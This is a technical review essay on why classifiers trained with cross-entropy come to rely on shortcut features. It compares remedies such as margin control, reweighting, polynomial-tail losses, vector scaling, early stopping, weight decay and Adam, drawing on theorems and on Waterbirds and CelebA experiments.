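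Two seeds are very few, especially for CelebA, where the cross-entropy baseline had a standard deviation of 9.4 points. That baseline's performance also depended heavily on learning rate and weight decay. Puli and colleagues tried eight combinations of the two on CelebA, and cross-entropy exceeded 60% with only two of them. One combination beat another by more than 20 points, about twice the gain from margin control in the table. All four margin-control losses stayed above 70% for every combination, once their own settings had been tuned with group labels.

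Puli and colleagues suggest that a large learning rate and strong weight decay keep margins from growing, much as margin control does. In the best cross-entropy run on CelebA, the selected model, from epoch 13, had a loss of about 0.4 in both the majority and minority groups. With a smaller learning rate, the minority group's loss was higher. These results fit their explanation, but early stopping could have had the same effect by ending training before the model memorized the exceptions to the shortcut.

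Margin control also had more settings to tune. On the image datasets, the search ranges allow 8 configurations for cross-entropy, 24 for σ-damp, 56 for σ-stitch and 96 for each penalty. Some of the extra settings are there because more than 75% of the examples in each dataset belong to one class. Puli and colleagues worried that a common limit on margins would make the models neglect the rarer class, so they gave each class its own temperature or target score.

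The cross-entropy baseline had no comparable adjustment. In CelebA, blond men are rare partly because blond hair is rare, so an adjustment in favor of the blond class could raise accuracy on blond men without making the model rely less on gender. A cross-entropy baseline with tuned class weights or offsets would help separate the effect of such an adjustment from the effect of margin control.

Perfect accuracy isn't a realistic target on CelebA. When Puli and colleagues trained with σ-damp on a subset where all groups were the same size, which removed the shortcut, worst-group accuracy was 89%. Many of the remaining errors were pictures of blond people whom the dataset labels as not blond.

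### Equal margins through memorization

Large image and language networks can fit their training data in many ways, so the theorem on equal margins doesn't apply to them. The earlier worked example, with a shortcut ten times as large as the core feature, shows what can go wrong.

The core feature and memorization can together bring every training margin to exactly 1, whatever the shortcut contributes to the majority margin. A margin-control loss therefore has the same value for all these solutions, even though the model misclassifies new minority inputs whenever the shortcut's contribution $a$ exceeds one half.

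The squared-logit penalty alone does not determine which equal-margin solution training reaches. Adding a small penalty on the squared length of the weights favors the shortest one, which has $a = 0.875$. Gradient descent on the squared-logit penalty reaches the same direction without a weight penalty if it starts from zero, because the weights then remain a linear combination of the training inputs, and only the shortest equal-margin solution has that form. This is also the max-margin direction, so margin control and cross-entropy lead to the same shortcut reliance in this example.

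Equal and maximum margins also coincide in other cases. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, cite earlier results showing that in linear models with enough dimensions, every training example becomes a support vector under cross-entropy, so all the margins are equal. They also prove that such training can leave a large error on the minority group when the imbalance is severe and the shortcut is about as strong as the core feature.

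Puli and colleagues acknowledge that overparameterized models have more than one equal-margin solution. They argue from their experiments that weight decay leads to a better solution among these than among max-margin ones. The accuracy gains are consistent with that argument, but they could also come from early stopping, class-specific targets or differences in how training proceeds under the new losses.

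### Why reweighting fades

A more familiar remedy is to keep cross-entropy but multiply the loss on minority examples by a weight, such as 19 when the majority is 19 times as large. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains why this has no lasting effect on a linear model that separates its training data. Weighting an example by 19 is equivalent to including it 19 times, and duplicates don't change the max-margin problem.

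The exponential tail of the loss explains how gradient descent comes to ignore the weight. At large margins, a weighted example has a loss of about

$$\omega e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log\omega)}$$

so the weight $\omega$ amounts to subtracting a constant from the margin. For $\omega = 19$, the constant is 2.9. That matters when margins are around 3, but becomes negligible relative to margins that grow without limit.

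The change is easy to follow for an example that affects only its own margin. The margin then grows at the rate $\omega e^{-m}$, so starting from zero it is $\log(1+\omega t)$ at time $t$. The example's influence on the weights is

$$\omega e^{-m} = \frac{\omega}{1+\omega t}$$

which approaches $1/t$ for any weight. An example with weight 19 starts with 19 times the influence of an unweighted one, but after 100 units of time its influence is only 1% greater.

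This helps explain why Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group errors in large networks even when they gave the groups equal weight. It also means reweighting can still help if training stops early. Wang and colleagues found that early stopping improved the accuracy of networks trained with weighted cross-entropy.

Removing majority examples, unlike giving them less weight, removes their constraints from the max-margin problem. Wang and colleagues found that training with cross-entropy on a balanced subset is a strong baseline, but Puli and colleagues caution that a model can overfit more easily on the smaller dataset.

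### Polynomial tails

Wang and colleagues keep the weights effective by changing the tail of the loss. Beyond a margin $\beta$, their loss is

$$\frac{1}{\left(m-(\beta-1)\right)^{\alpha}}$$

with $\alpha > 0$, and below $\beta$ it can follow a suitably scaled logistic loss. For linearly separable data and small enough steps, they prove that gradient descent converges to the unit vector $\theta$ that minimizes

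$$\sum_i \frac{\omega_i}{(y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i)^{\alpha}}$$

among those that classify all the training examples correctly. The weights are part of this expression, so they affect the final direction. At large margins, a weight now acts like dividing the margin by $\omega^{1/\alpha}$, and growing margins don't make a division negligible as they do a subtraction.

When $\alpha = 1$ and an example affects only its own margin, that margin eventually grows at a rate of about $\omega/m^2$. The margin is therefore close to $(3\omega t)^{1/3}$, and the example's influence is proportional to $\omega^{1/3}$. With a weight of 19, its influence stays only 2.7 times that of an example with weight 1. A group outnumbered 19 to 1 needs a weight of $19^3$, or 6,859, on each example to have the same total influence as the majority.

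Wang and colleagues analyze cubed weights on a task with two classes of unequal size and many more dimensions than examples. They prove that the test error of their classifier goes to zero as the problem grows, if the signal is strong enough. In the same setting, when the imbalance is severe, the max-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 on a balanced test set. The theorem concerns rare classes rather than shortcuts, so it doesn't directly show that the same weights make a model use the core feature.

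Their CelebA experiment does include a shortcut. They trained ResNet-50 without regularization on 2% of the training set, which left 33 examples in the smallest group, and continued past 100% training accuracy. Over ten seeds, training with the weighted polynomial loss gave significantly higher average accuracy than weighted cross-entropy on a test set with equal groups. Squaring the weights further increased accuracy with the polynomial loss but made little difference with cross-entropy.

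On a second task, distinguishing cats from dogs with ten times as many cats as dogs, the polynomial loss was about 2 points behind the best method, vector scaling. Vector scaling had needed an extended search for good settings, and it reached only 58.6% with its published settings.

### Demanding larger minority margins

Vector scaling changes the margins inside the loss instead of relying on weights. Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues introduced it in 2021, in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*. For an example in group $g$, the loss is

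$$\omega_g \log\left(1 + e^{\iota_g}\,e^{-\Delta_g m}\right)$$

where $\omega_g$ is a weight, $\iota_g$ an additive adjustment and $\Delta_g$ a multiplicative one. At large margins, the loss is approximately $e^{-(\Delta_g m - \iota_g - \log\omega_g)}$. The additive adjustment fades in the same way as the weight, while $\Delta_g$ continues to multiply the margin.

Kini and colleagues prove that, for linear models on separable data, the weight direction that minimizes the loss approaches that of a modified SVM as the limit on the length of the model's weights rises. This SVM requires a margin of at least $1/\Delta_g$ from each group $g$. The loss weights and additive adjustments do not affect this direction. If $\Delta_g$ is 1 for the majority and 0.2 for the minority, minority examples need a margin five times as large.

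At the start of training, when all scores are zero, an example's influence is proportional to $\omega_g\Delta_g$, so setting $\Delta_g = 0.2$ for the minority cuts its influence to a fifth. A larger weight or additive adjustment can compensate during this phase. In experiments on synthetic data, combining the additive and multiplicative adjustments made training much faster than using the multiplicative one alone.

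Larger minority margins can discourage a shortcut even when the model is able to memorize. Suppose the worked example requires a margin of 1 from the majority and $r$ from the minority. Memorization must then supply $r - 1 + 2a$, where $a$ is again the shortcut's contribution. Since the cost is the square of this amount, a larger $r$ makes each further increase in shortcut reliance more expensive. Minimizing the length of the weights gives

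$$a = \frac{1 - (r-1)/15}{1.143}$$

which falls below one half when $r$ exceeds 7.4. The table compares the remedies for the worked example with 190 majority examples, so that the ten minority examples make up 5% of the data. All margins are scaled so that the majority has a margin of 1.

| Training objective | Shortcut's share of the majority margin | Margin of a new minority input |
|---|---|---|
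| Cross-entropy, with any group weights | 0.87 | −0.75 |
| Margin control, shortest solution | 0.87 | −0.75 |
| Polynomial tail, no weights | 0.92 | −0.84 |
| Polynomial tail, minority weight 19 | 0.87 | −0.74 |
| Polynomial tail, minority weight 361 | 0.67 | −0.35 |
| Polynomial tail, minority weight 6,859 | −0.17 | +1.35 |
| Vector scaling, minority margin 5 times as large | 0.64 | −0.28 |
| Vector scaling, minority margin 19 times as large | −0.17 | +1.35 |

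A polynomial tail alone makes the model rely slightly more on the shortcut, because the number of majority examples now affects the result. Strong enough weights or margin factors remove the reliance. The last of these overcorrects, so the model treats the shortcut as weak evidence against the label it usually indicates.

Equal margins therefore help only when memorization is limited. When a model can memorize freely, the objective has to require minority margins so large that they are harder to reach by memorizing than by giving up the shortcut.

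Behnia and colleagues prove a related result for linear models on random data with noisy core and shortcut features. If the multiplicative factors are roughly proportional to the group sizes and the other adjustments are suitably matched, worst-group error goes to zero as the dimension grows. With weights and additive adjustments alone, the error can stay above a fixed positive value.

Their guarantee requires the shortcut to be no stronger than the core feature, so it does not cover the tenfold difference in the worked example. It also requires the number of dimensions to grow faster than the square of the number of examples, though they suspect this condition is stricter than necessary.

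Kini and colleagues tested the adjustments on Waterbirds with a ResNet50, which they trained for 300 epochs and evaluated at the end. They set the factors by a rule based on group size, without tuning. For waterbirds on land, the rule gives a target margin about 3.4 times that of the largest group. They also combined the adjustments with Sagawa and colleagues' distributionally robust optimization, which concentrates training on the groups with the highest loss. The table shows worst-group accuracy over ten runs.

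| Adjustment | Alone | With robust optimization |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1 ± 2.2 | 75.2 ± 2.1 |
| Additive | 70.1 ± 2.6 | 74.3 ± 2.5 |
| Multiplicative | 75.4 ± 2.2 | 79.9 ± 1.5 |
| Both | 76.7 ± 2.3 | 78.9 ± 1.0 |

Multiplicative adjustments helped much more than additive ones in a network trained for a long time, which fits the theory. This is better evidence for the importance of late training than the margin-control results, which used early stopping and only two seeds. But vector scaling needs a group label for every training example, so researchers must already know what the shortcut is. The results also don't show that the original network relied on the background because of its margin bias. Demanding larger minority margins could counteract that reliance even if it had another cause.

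### Confidence in the remaining errors

Margin control gives the logits a finite target, so it limits confidence even if the model still uses the shortcut. In the worked example, the squared-logit penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ only rescales the scores. All training examples have a margin of about 1.18, and new minority inputs have an average margin of −0.88. At that average margin, the wrong label has a probability of about 0.71, whereas under cross-entropy it approaches 1.

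Vector scaling and polynomial tails don't stop the logits from growing, so any minority inputs that the final direction still misclassifies become confident errors as training continues. This can happen sooner with a polynomial tail. For a single example with weight 1, a polynomial tail with $\alpha = 1$ gives a margin of about 144 after a million units of time, compared with 13.8 for the exponential loss. Anyone who needs usable probabilities would have to rescale the model's scores first.

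The experiments measure these effects only indirectly. Puli and colleagues report accuracy and, for some models, the average loss in each group, but not how confident the models are when they misclassify minority examples. Kini and colleagues also compare their methods by accuracy, as do Wang and colleagues.

A group's average loss limits how many confident errors it can contain. An error that gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 4.6, so if the average loss is 0.4, as it is for the minority group in the best cross-entropy run on CelebA, at most 9% of the group's examples can be errors that confident. But this group combines blond men with the far more numerous dark-haired women, so the share among blond men alone could be much higher.

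## Whether real training reaches the regime the theorems describe

The max-margin theorem describes a linear model trained forever by gradient descent, with no penalty on the weights. The networks in the Waterbirds and CelebA experiments have many layers, start from pretrained weights and stop after a limited number of epochs. Most also use weight decay, and some use Adam instead of plain gradient descent. These differences matter more for the direction of the weights than for the growth of the logits. A model can become very confident while its weights are still far from their limiting direction, and that direction depends on the architecture and the optimizer.

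### Deep networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theorem to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights $\theta$ by a positive number $c$ multiplies every score by $c^H$, for some fixed $H$. ReLU networks, whose activations replace negative values with zero, are homogeneous if they have no skip connections and no offsets after the first layer, and $H$ is then the number of layers.

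The result applies to cross-entropy and similar losses once the total training loss has fallen below $\log 2$, which guarantees that every training example is classified correctly. From then on, the loss goes to zero and the length of the weight vector grows in proportion to $(\log t)^{1/H}$. The logits therefore grow roughly as $\log t$, as in a linear model. In a four-layer network ($H = 4$), a 19% increase in the weights doubles the logits.

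To compare directions, Lyu and Li divide the smallest training margin by $\|\theta\|^H$. This normalized margin can dip briefly, but a smoothed version $\tilde\gamma$ never falls. With $\hat\theta$ for the direction of the weights, they prove that

$$\frac{d\log\tilde\gamma}{d\log\|\theta\|} \;\geq\; H\left\|\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\log\|\theta\|}\right\|^2$$

The right side is positive whenever the network's direction is changing, so any such change raises the smoothed margin. The proof requires infinitely small steps for ReLU networks and smooth activations for ordinary gradient descent.

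The direction approaches a KKT point of the problem of finding the shortest $\theta$ that gives every training example a margin $m_n(\theta)$ of at least 1. At such a point,

$$\theta = \sum_n \alpha_n \nabla m_n(\theta)$$

where no $\alpha_n$ is negative and only examples with a margin of exactly 1 have a positive one. In a linear model, only the max-margin solution meets these conditions. In a deep network, other solutions can meet them too, and *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* points out that some are not even local optima.

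Even a two-parameter network can have a KKT point that is not a local optimum. Suppose the network gives the core feature a weight of $u_c^2$ and the shortcut a weight of $u_s^2$, so $H = 2$. The training set has only majority examples, and the shortcut is twice as large as the core feature, so the margin is $u_c^2 + 2u_s^2$. The shortest parameter vector with a margin of at least 1 is $(u_c, u_s) = (0, 0.71)$, which uses only the shortcut. But $(1, 0)$, which uses only the core feature, is also a KKT point, because the gradient of the margin there is $(2, 0)$, which is parallel to the parameter vector. It is not a local optimum, because a slightly larger $u_s$ would allow a shorter vector with the same margin.

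Lyu and Li also prove that the limiting weights solve an SVM problem for a linear model whose features are the gradients of the network's score with respect to its weights. At $(1, 0)$, the gradient for $u_s$ is zero, so that SVM doesn't use the shortcut. The network reaches the largest margin possible with the features it has learned, but other features may allow a larger one.

The starting point can also matter for an extremely long time. If the tiny network starts at $u_c = 1$ and $u_s = 0.01$ and trains on the exponential loss, the shortcut eventually takes over, but after a trillion units of time it still contributes less than 1% of a margin of about 32. It contributes half only when the margin reaches 10,000, which takes more than $10^{4000}$ units of time. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* describes a related result for networks of this type. If training stops at a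 fixed loss, such as $10^{-10}$, the scale of the initial weights determines which norm the solution approximately minimizes.

Lyu and Li measured normalized margins in small convolutional networks trained on MNIST handwritten digits. To speed up training, they increased the step size as the loss fell.

| Epoch | Training loss | Normalized margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | $10^{-10}$ | 0.00006 | 99.3% |
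| 107 | $10^{-20}$ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | $10^{-120}$ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | $10^{-882}$ | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

The margin grew about 20-fold while test accuracy barely changed, although the network became more robust to small changes in the images. With a constant step size, the margin after 10,000 epochs was about 0.00018, which is at most about 15% of the largest normalized margin available to the network.

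Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Position* that margin maximization in modern networks should produce a rising normalized margin and a last layer that turns toward the SVM solution. Diaz-Rodriguez credits Lyu and Li with finding both, but Lyu and Li report only margins, accuracy and robustness in their experiments, not the angle to an SVM solution. Their theorem also excludes ResNets, the usual architecture for Waterbirds, because skip connections break homogeneity.

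### The first part of training

Even in a linear model, the distance to the max-margin direction shrinks only as $1/\log t$. In *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, Bao (2026) studies how close the weights get to that direction early in training. In two simulations with points in a plane, the weight vector quickly turned most of the way toward it, while the vector's length was still growing.

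The theorem bounds $V$, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the weights and the max-margin direction. It assumes a linear model, separable data with inputs of length at most 1, and a small fixed step size. Bao proves it for the exponential loss and extends it to the logistic loss. During early training, $V$ is at most a constant minus a multiple of $\log\log t$, and at least an expression of the same form with different constants. The time needed to reduce $V$ by a given amount therefore grows doubly exponentially with that amount. Bao describes this as much faster than the asymptotic rate, under which reaching $V = \delta$ takes a time of about $\exp(\delta^{-1/2})$.

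That comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the result covers only a limited range of angles. If the smallest margin of a unit-length separator is at most $\gamma$, Bao can generally guarantee a cosine of only about $\gamma$, or $\sqrt\gamma$ for the most favorable datasets. Over that range, the constants matter more than the form of the rate, and they are enormous. For $\gamma = 0.5$ and an average margin of 0.8, the proven upper bound on the time needed to raise the cosine from 0.4 to 0.5 has more than 100 million digits. The simulations are better evidence that early alignment is fast.

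Weak alignment with the max-margin direction is also poor evidence of how much a model relies on the shortcut. In the worked example with ten minority examples and a shortcut ten times as large as the core feature, scaling the longest inputs to length 1 gives $\gamma = 0.14$. All the training margins are equal in this example, so the guarantee covers only cosines up to 0.14. The max-margin direction relies mainly on the shortcut, but a weight vector that uses only the core feature has a cosine of 0.35 with it, so a model could exceed the guaranteed alignment without using the shortcut at all.

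### Stopping early

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, compare the limit of training with the best point along the way. Their inputs $x$ follow a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, and the label is $+1$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-w^*\cdot x})$ for some true weight vector $w^*$. No model can predict such noisy labels perfectly on new data, but the training set is almost surely separable because the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples.

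Calibration error here is the average squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities. If gradient descent continues forever, this error stays above a positive constant and the expected logistic loss on new data goes to infinity. For example, suppose an input has the label $+1$ in 70% of cases. As the logits grow, the model's probability of $+1$ goes to 1 or 0, so the squared error goes to 0.09 or 0.49. The expected loss on that input grows without bound because the predicted probability of one label approaches zero, but that label still occurs some of the time.

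Stopping at the right time avoids both problems. If $w^*$ has finite length, training can stop when the model's training loss first falls to that of $w^*$. More generally, Wu and colleagues use $w^*_{0:k}$, which keeps only the $k$ components of $w^*$ that contribute most to the variance of the score. The proof relies on an inequality that holds for any comparison vector $u$ and any step size $\eta$ that is small enough:

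$$\frac{\|w_t - u\|^2}{2\eta t} + \hat L(w_t) \;\leq\; \hat L(u) + \frac{\|u\|^2}{2\eta t}$$

As long as the model's average training loss $\hat L$ is at least that of $u$, its weights are no farther from $u$ than $u$ is from zero. Their length is then at most $2\|u\|$, so stopping limits the logits as well as the training time.

With $n$ training examples and high probability, the stopped model's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most about

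$$\sqrt{\frac{\max\{1,\ \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\,\|w^*_{0:k}\|^2\}\,\log^2 n}{n}} \;+\; \|w^*_{k:\infty}\|^2_\Sigma$$

up to constant factors. The trace $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the average squared length of the inputs, and the last term is the variance of the part of the true score that $w^*_{0:k}$ leaves out. If $k$ grows slowly enough with $n$, both terms go to zero. The predicted probabilities then approach the true ones, and accuracy approaches the best possible.

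Early stopping can also improve the predicted classes, which rescaling the limiting model's logits doesn't change. For one class of problems, where the true score depends on only a few directions, every linear model that fits all $n$ training labels has an error rate above the optimum by at least a constant multiple of $1/\sqrt{\log n}$. Going from 1,000 to a million examples lowers this bound by only 29%. An early-stopped model needs only polynomially many examples to reach a small excess error. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 dimensions, loss and error rate on new data were both low at a suitable stopping time, then rose as the model fit the rest of the training set.

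The stopping time depends on $w^*$, which nobody knows in practice. Wu and colleagues present the theorem as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time, not as a practical algorithm. A validation set can help choose when to stop, but the theorem does not cover that procedure.

The data also contain no shortcut that fails for a minority group. If they did, a model could be well calibrated on the training distribution but confidently wrong on that group. This would happen, for example, if we stopped the linear model of early training described earlier when the shortcut's contribution first levels off.

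### Weight decay

Wu and colleagues also compare $w_t$, the weights after $t$ steps of gradient descent from zero, with $u_\lambda$, the finite weights that minimize the loss plus a weight-decay penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$. They set $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. For any smooth convex loss and small enough $\eta$, they prove that the length of $w_t$ is between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of $u_\lambda$, and that the angle between the two vectors is at most 45°.

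The earlier training set with a single example and the exponential loss shows what these finite solutions look like.

| $\lambda$ | Margin with weight decay | Probability | Margin after $\eta t = 1/\lambda$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 0.967 | 4.6 | 0.990 |
| 0.0001 | 7.2 | 0.9993 | 9.2 | 0.9999 |

Weight decay stops the growth of the logits, but at a common strength such as 0.0001 it still allows margins large enough to produce probabilities very close to 1.

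The angle bound is too loose to show that early stopping and weight decay lead a model to rely on the same feature. In the two-feature example, the weight vectors $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ are just 37° apart, but only the first classifies minority examples correctly.

On separable data, both paths approach the max-margin direction. Wu and colleagues prove that the distance between them also goes to zero for a suitable choice of $\lambda$ at each $t$, if the support vectors span the same space as the whole training set. Without this condition, the distance can grow without limit, as they show with a dataset of two points.

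Lyu and Li cite a result that, for homogeneous networks, the global minimum of the loss with weight decay also approaches the max-margin direction as the penalty goes to zero. Gradient descent may not find the global minimum of a deep network, so we can't infer from this result which feature a trained network uses.

### What Adam maximizes

Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that, in linear logistic regression, Adam converges to the separator with the largest $L^\infty$ margin, which is the smallest training margin divided by the largest absolute weight. For some step-size schedules, convergence takes polynomial time. But *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 analysis of RMSprop, a close relative of Adam. In that analysis, homogeneous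 networks trained with RMSprop converge to a KKT point of the $L^2$ max-margin problem, as they do under gradient descent.

A small stability constant $\epsilon$, which prevents division by zero, can account for this difference. Without the running averages, the update to a weight with gradient $g$ is

$$-\eta\,\frac{g}{|g| + \epsilon}$$

When $|g|$ is much larger than $\epsilon$, every weight moves by about $\eta$ regardless of the size of its gradient, which gives the $L^\infty$ bias. When $|g|$ is much smaller than $\epsilon$, the update is close to $-\eta g/\epsilon$, which is gradient descent with a larger step size. On separable data, the gradient goes to zero, so any fixed positive $\epsilon$ eventually leads to the $L^2$ bias, while setting $\epsilon = 0$ preserves the $L^\infty$ bias.

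In the single-example problem, the gradient falls below $10^{-8}$, a common value of Adam's $\epsilon$, at a margin of 18.4. With a step size of 0.001, the simplified update reaches that margin after about 18,400 steps, whereas gradient descent takes 100 billion. Ordinary training with Adam is therefore likely to end long before the $L^2$ bias takes over. Adam can also enlarge the logits much faster than gradient descent.

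Batch size also affects which margin Adam maximizes. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) studies Adam with one training example per step and constructs datasets on which it converges to the $L^2$ max-margin separator. This can happen even without $\epsilon$. If every feature is $+1$ or $-1$, each example's gradient has the same size for every weight, so Adam divides all the updates by the same number and moves in the same direction as gradient descent. In general, the margin that per-sample Adam maximizes depends on the dataset. Signum, an optimizer that uses only the sign of an averaged gradient, keeps its $L^\infty$ bias at any batch size.

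These norms can favor different features. The table below reuses the worked example and assumes that each minority example's noise consists of 300 values of $+1$ or $-1$ in its own input dimensions. It includes the $L^1$ margin because AdaBoost with tiny steps maximizes that margin.

| Norm | Shortcut's share of the majority margin | Margin of a new minority input |
|---|---|---|
| $L^1$ | 0 | +1 |
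| $L^2$ | 0.87 | −0.75 |
| $L^\infty$ | 0.91 | −0.82 |

Memorization barely increases the $L^\infty$ norm, because it can spread over many weights without increasing the largest one. With 100 minority examples instead of ten, the shortcut's share falls to 0.43 under $L^2$ but stays at 0.91 under $L^\infty$. This arrangement of the noise favors memorization, but the example shows that replacing gradient descent with Adam need not reduce the margin-based incentive to use a shortcut.

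### Adam and SGD on shortcut data

In experiments, however, Adam relied less on shortcuts than stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in several tasks. Vasudeva and colleagues trained two-layer networks to separate images of the digit 0 from images of 1 and 2, with a patch whose color always matched the label. When they switched the colors on the test images, accuracy was 86% with Adam and 66.6% with SGD.

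The experiments also used the Dominoes dataset, in which each image shows a car or truck with a digit above it. The vehicle determines the label, and the digit agrees with the label in 95% of examples. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent for Dominoes and four other datasets. MultiNLI is a text task in which words like "not" act as a shortcut for predicting that two sentences contradict each other.

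| Dataset | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 14.2 ± 3.2 |
| Dominoes, last layer retrained on balanced data | 71.0 ± 0.6 | 84.7 ± 0.2 |
| Waterbirds | 72.0 ± 0.9 | 73.4 ± 2.6 |
| CelebA | 67.6 ± 3.1 | 68.2 ± 2.7 |
| MultiNLI | 54.4 ± 1.6 | 67.2 ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 69.6 ± 2.2 |

On Dominoes, models trained with Adam clearly learned more about the vehicles than those trained with SGD, although their worst-group accuracy was still very low without retraining. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the differences between the optimizers are smaller than the variation between runs, even though Adam's step size and weight decay were tuned while SGD used fixed values. The large gaps on the text datasets may partly reflect poor training with SGD in general, since its average accuracy over the groups on CivilComments was also 11 points lower than Adam's.

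Vasudeva and colleagues analyze a two-layer network with a linear loss, which has a constant slope, and replace Adam with updates that use only the sign of each gradient. In this setting, gradient descent aligns every neuron with the simpler of two useful features, while sign updates also learn the other one. Their theory does not cover margin maximization.

A similar effect can reduce the shortcut's early lead. With sign updates, the shortcut and core weights change at the same speed. In Puli and colleagues' linear simulation, the shortcut's contribution to the score would then initially grow only 10 times as fast as the core feature's, instead of 80 times. Adam's advantage on shortcut data therefore seems more likely to come from early training than from the limit, where the $L^\infty$ bias can favor the shortcut.

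### Rounding errors

Rounding can also stop training when logits grow very large. In the common 32-bit format, adding $e^{-m}$ to 1 gives exactly 1 once $m$ exceeds about 16.6. If the correct logit leads by more than that in a binary task, a standard softmax calculation returns a probability of exactly 1 and a loss of exactly zero, and the gradient on the correct logit disappears. Reaching this threshold would take about 17 million units of time at the logarithmic rate of the single-example problem. With 64-bit numbers, the threshold is 36.7.

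*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) calls this softmax collapse and links it to grokking, in which a network begins to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. Without regularization, rounding errors could stop training before the network generalized. Preventing the collapse led to generalization on the common grokking tasks, in simple feedforward networks and in transformers. Computing softmax with 64-bit numbers postpones the errors. Another remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential $e^x$ with $1 + x$ for positive logits and $1/(1-x)$ for negative ones.

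StableMax prevents rounding errors, but it also makes the loss fall as a power of the margin instead of exponentially. As with other polynomial tails, this can change the direction that training approaches. Lyu and Li avoided the numerical problem without changing the loss. They computed each loss relative to the previous epoch's, which let them continue training at losses far below the smallest number a 64-bit format can store.

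Softmax collapse makes cross-entropy behave somewhat like the hinge loss, so the weights can stop at a separator that depends on where training started. The grokking results also show that a network's predictions on new data can change greatly after it has fitted the training set, but those experiments did not test whether such late changes would move a network toward a shortcut or away from it.

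### What an ordinary run reaches

The comparison between stopping and weight decay gives a rough idea of how far an ordinary run gets. On Waterbirds, 300 epochs with batches of 128 images take about 11,400 steps. With the step size of 0.001 and momentum of 0.9 that Vasudeva and colleagues used for SGD, $\eta t$ is effectively about 114, which corresponds to a weight penalty of about 0.009, nearly 90 times their weight decay of 0.0001. The correspondence holds only for convex losses and starting weights of zero, so it is only a rough guide for a deep network. The estimate suggests that stopping often limits the weights more than weight decay does.

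Logit growth matters even in such short runs. In the single-example problem, the margin at $\eta t = 114$ is 4.7, which gives a probability of 0.991. A model that relies on a shortcut can therefore make very confident errors while still far from the infinite limit. Adam can speed up this growth, and strong weight decay or early stopping can limit it.

The theorems' conclusions about direction are much less certain to hold in real training. Lyu and Li's theorem supports a tendency toward larger normalized margins, but not convergence to the global max-margin solution, and their measurements show how slowly margins can grow. In Puli and colleagues' CelebA baseline, adjusting only the learning rate and weight decay changed worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points, which suggests that such settings affect which features a network uses. The vector-scaling results on Waterbirds suggest that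 late training still influences the direction, but they do not show that the original network had come close to its max-margin direction.
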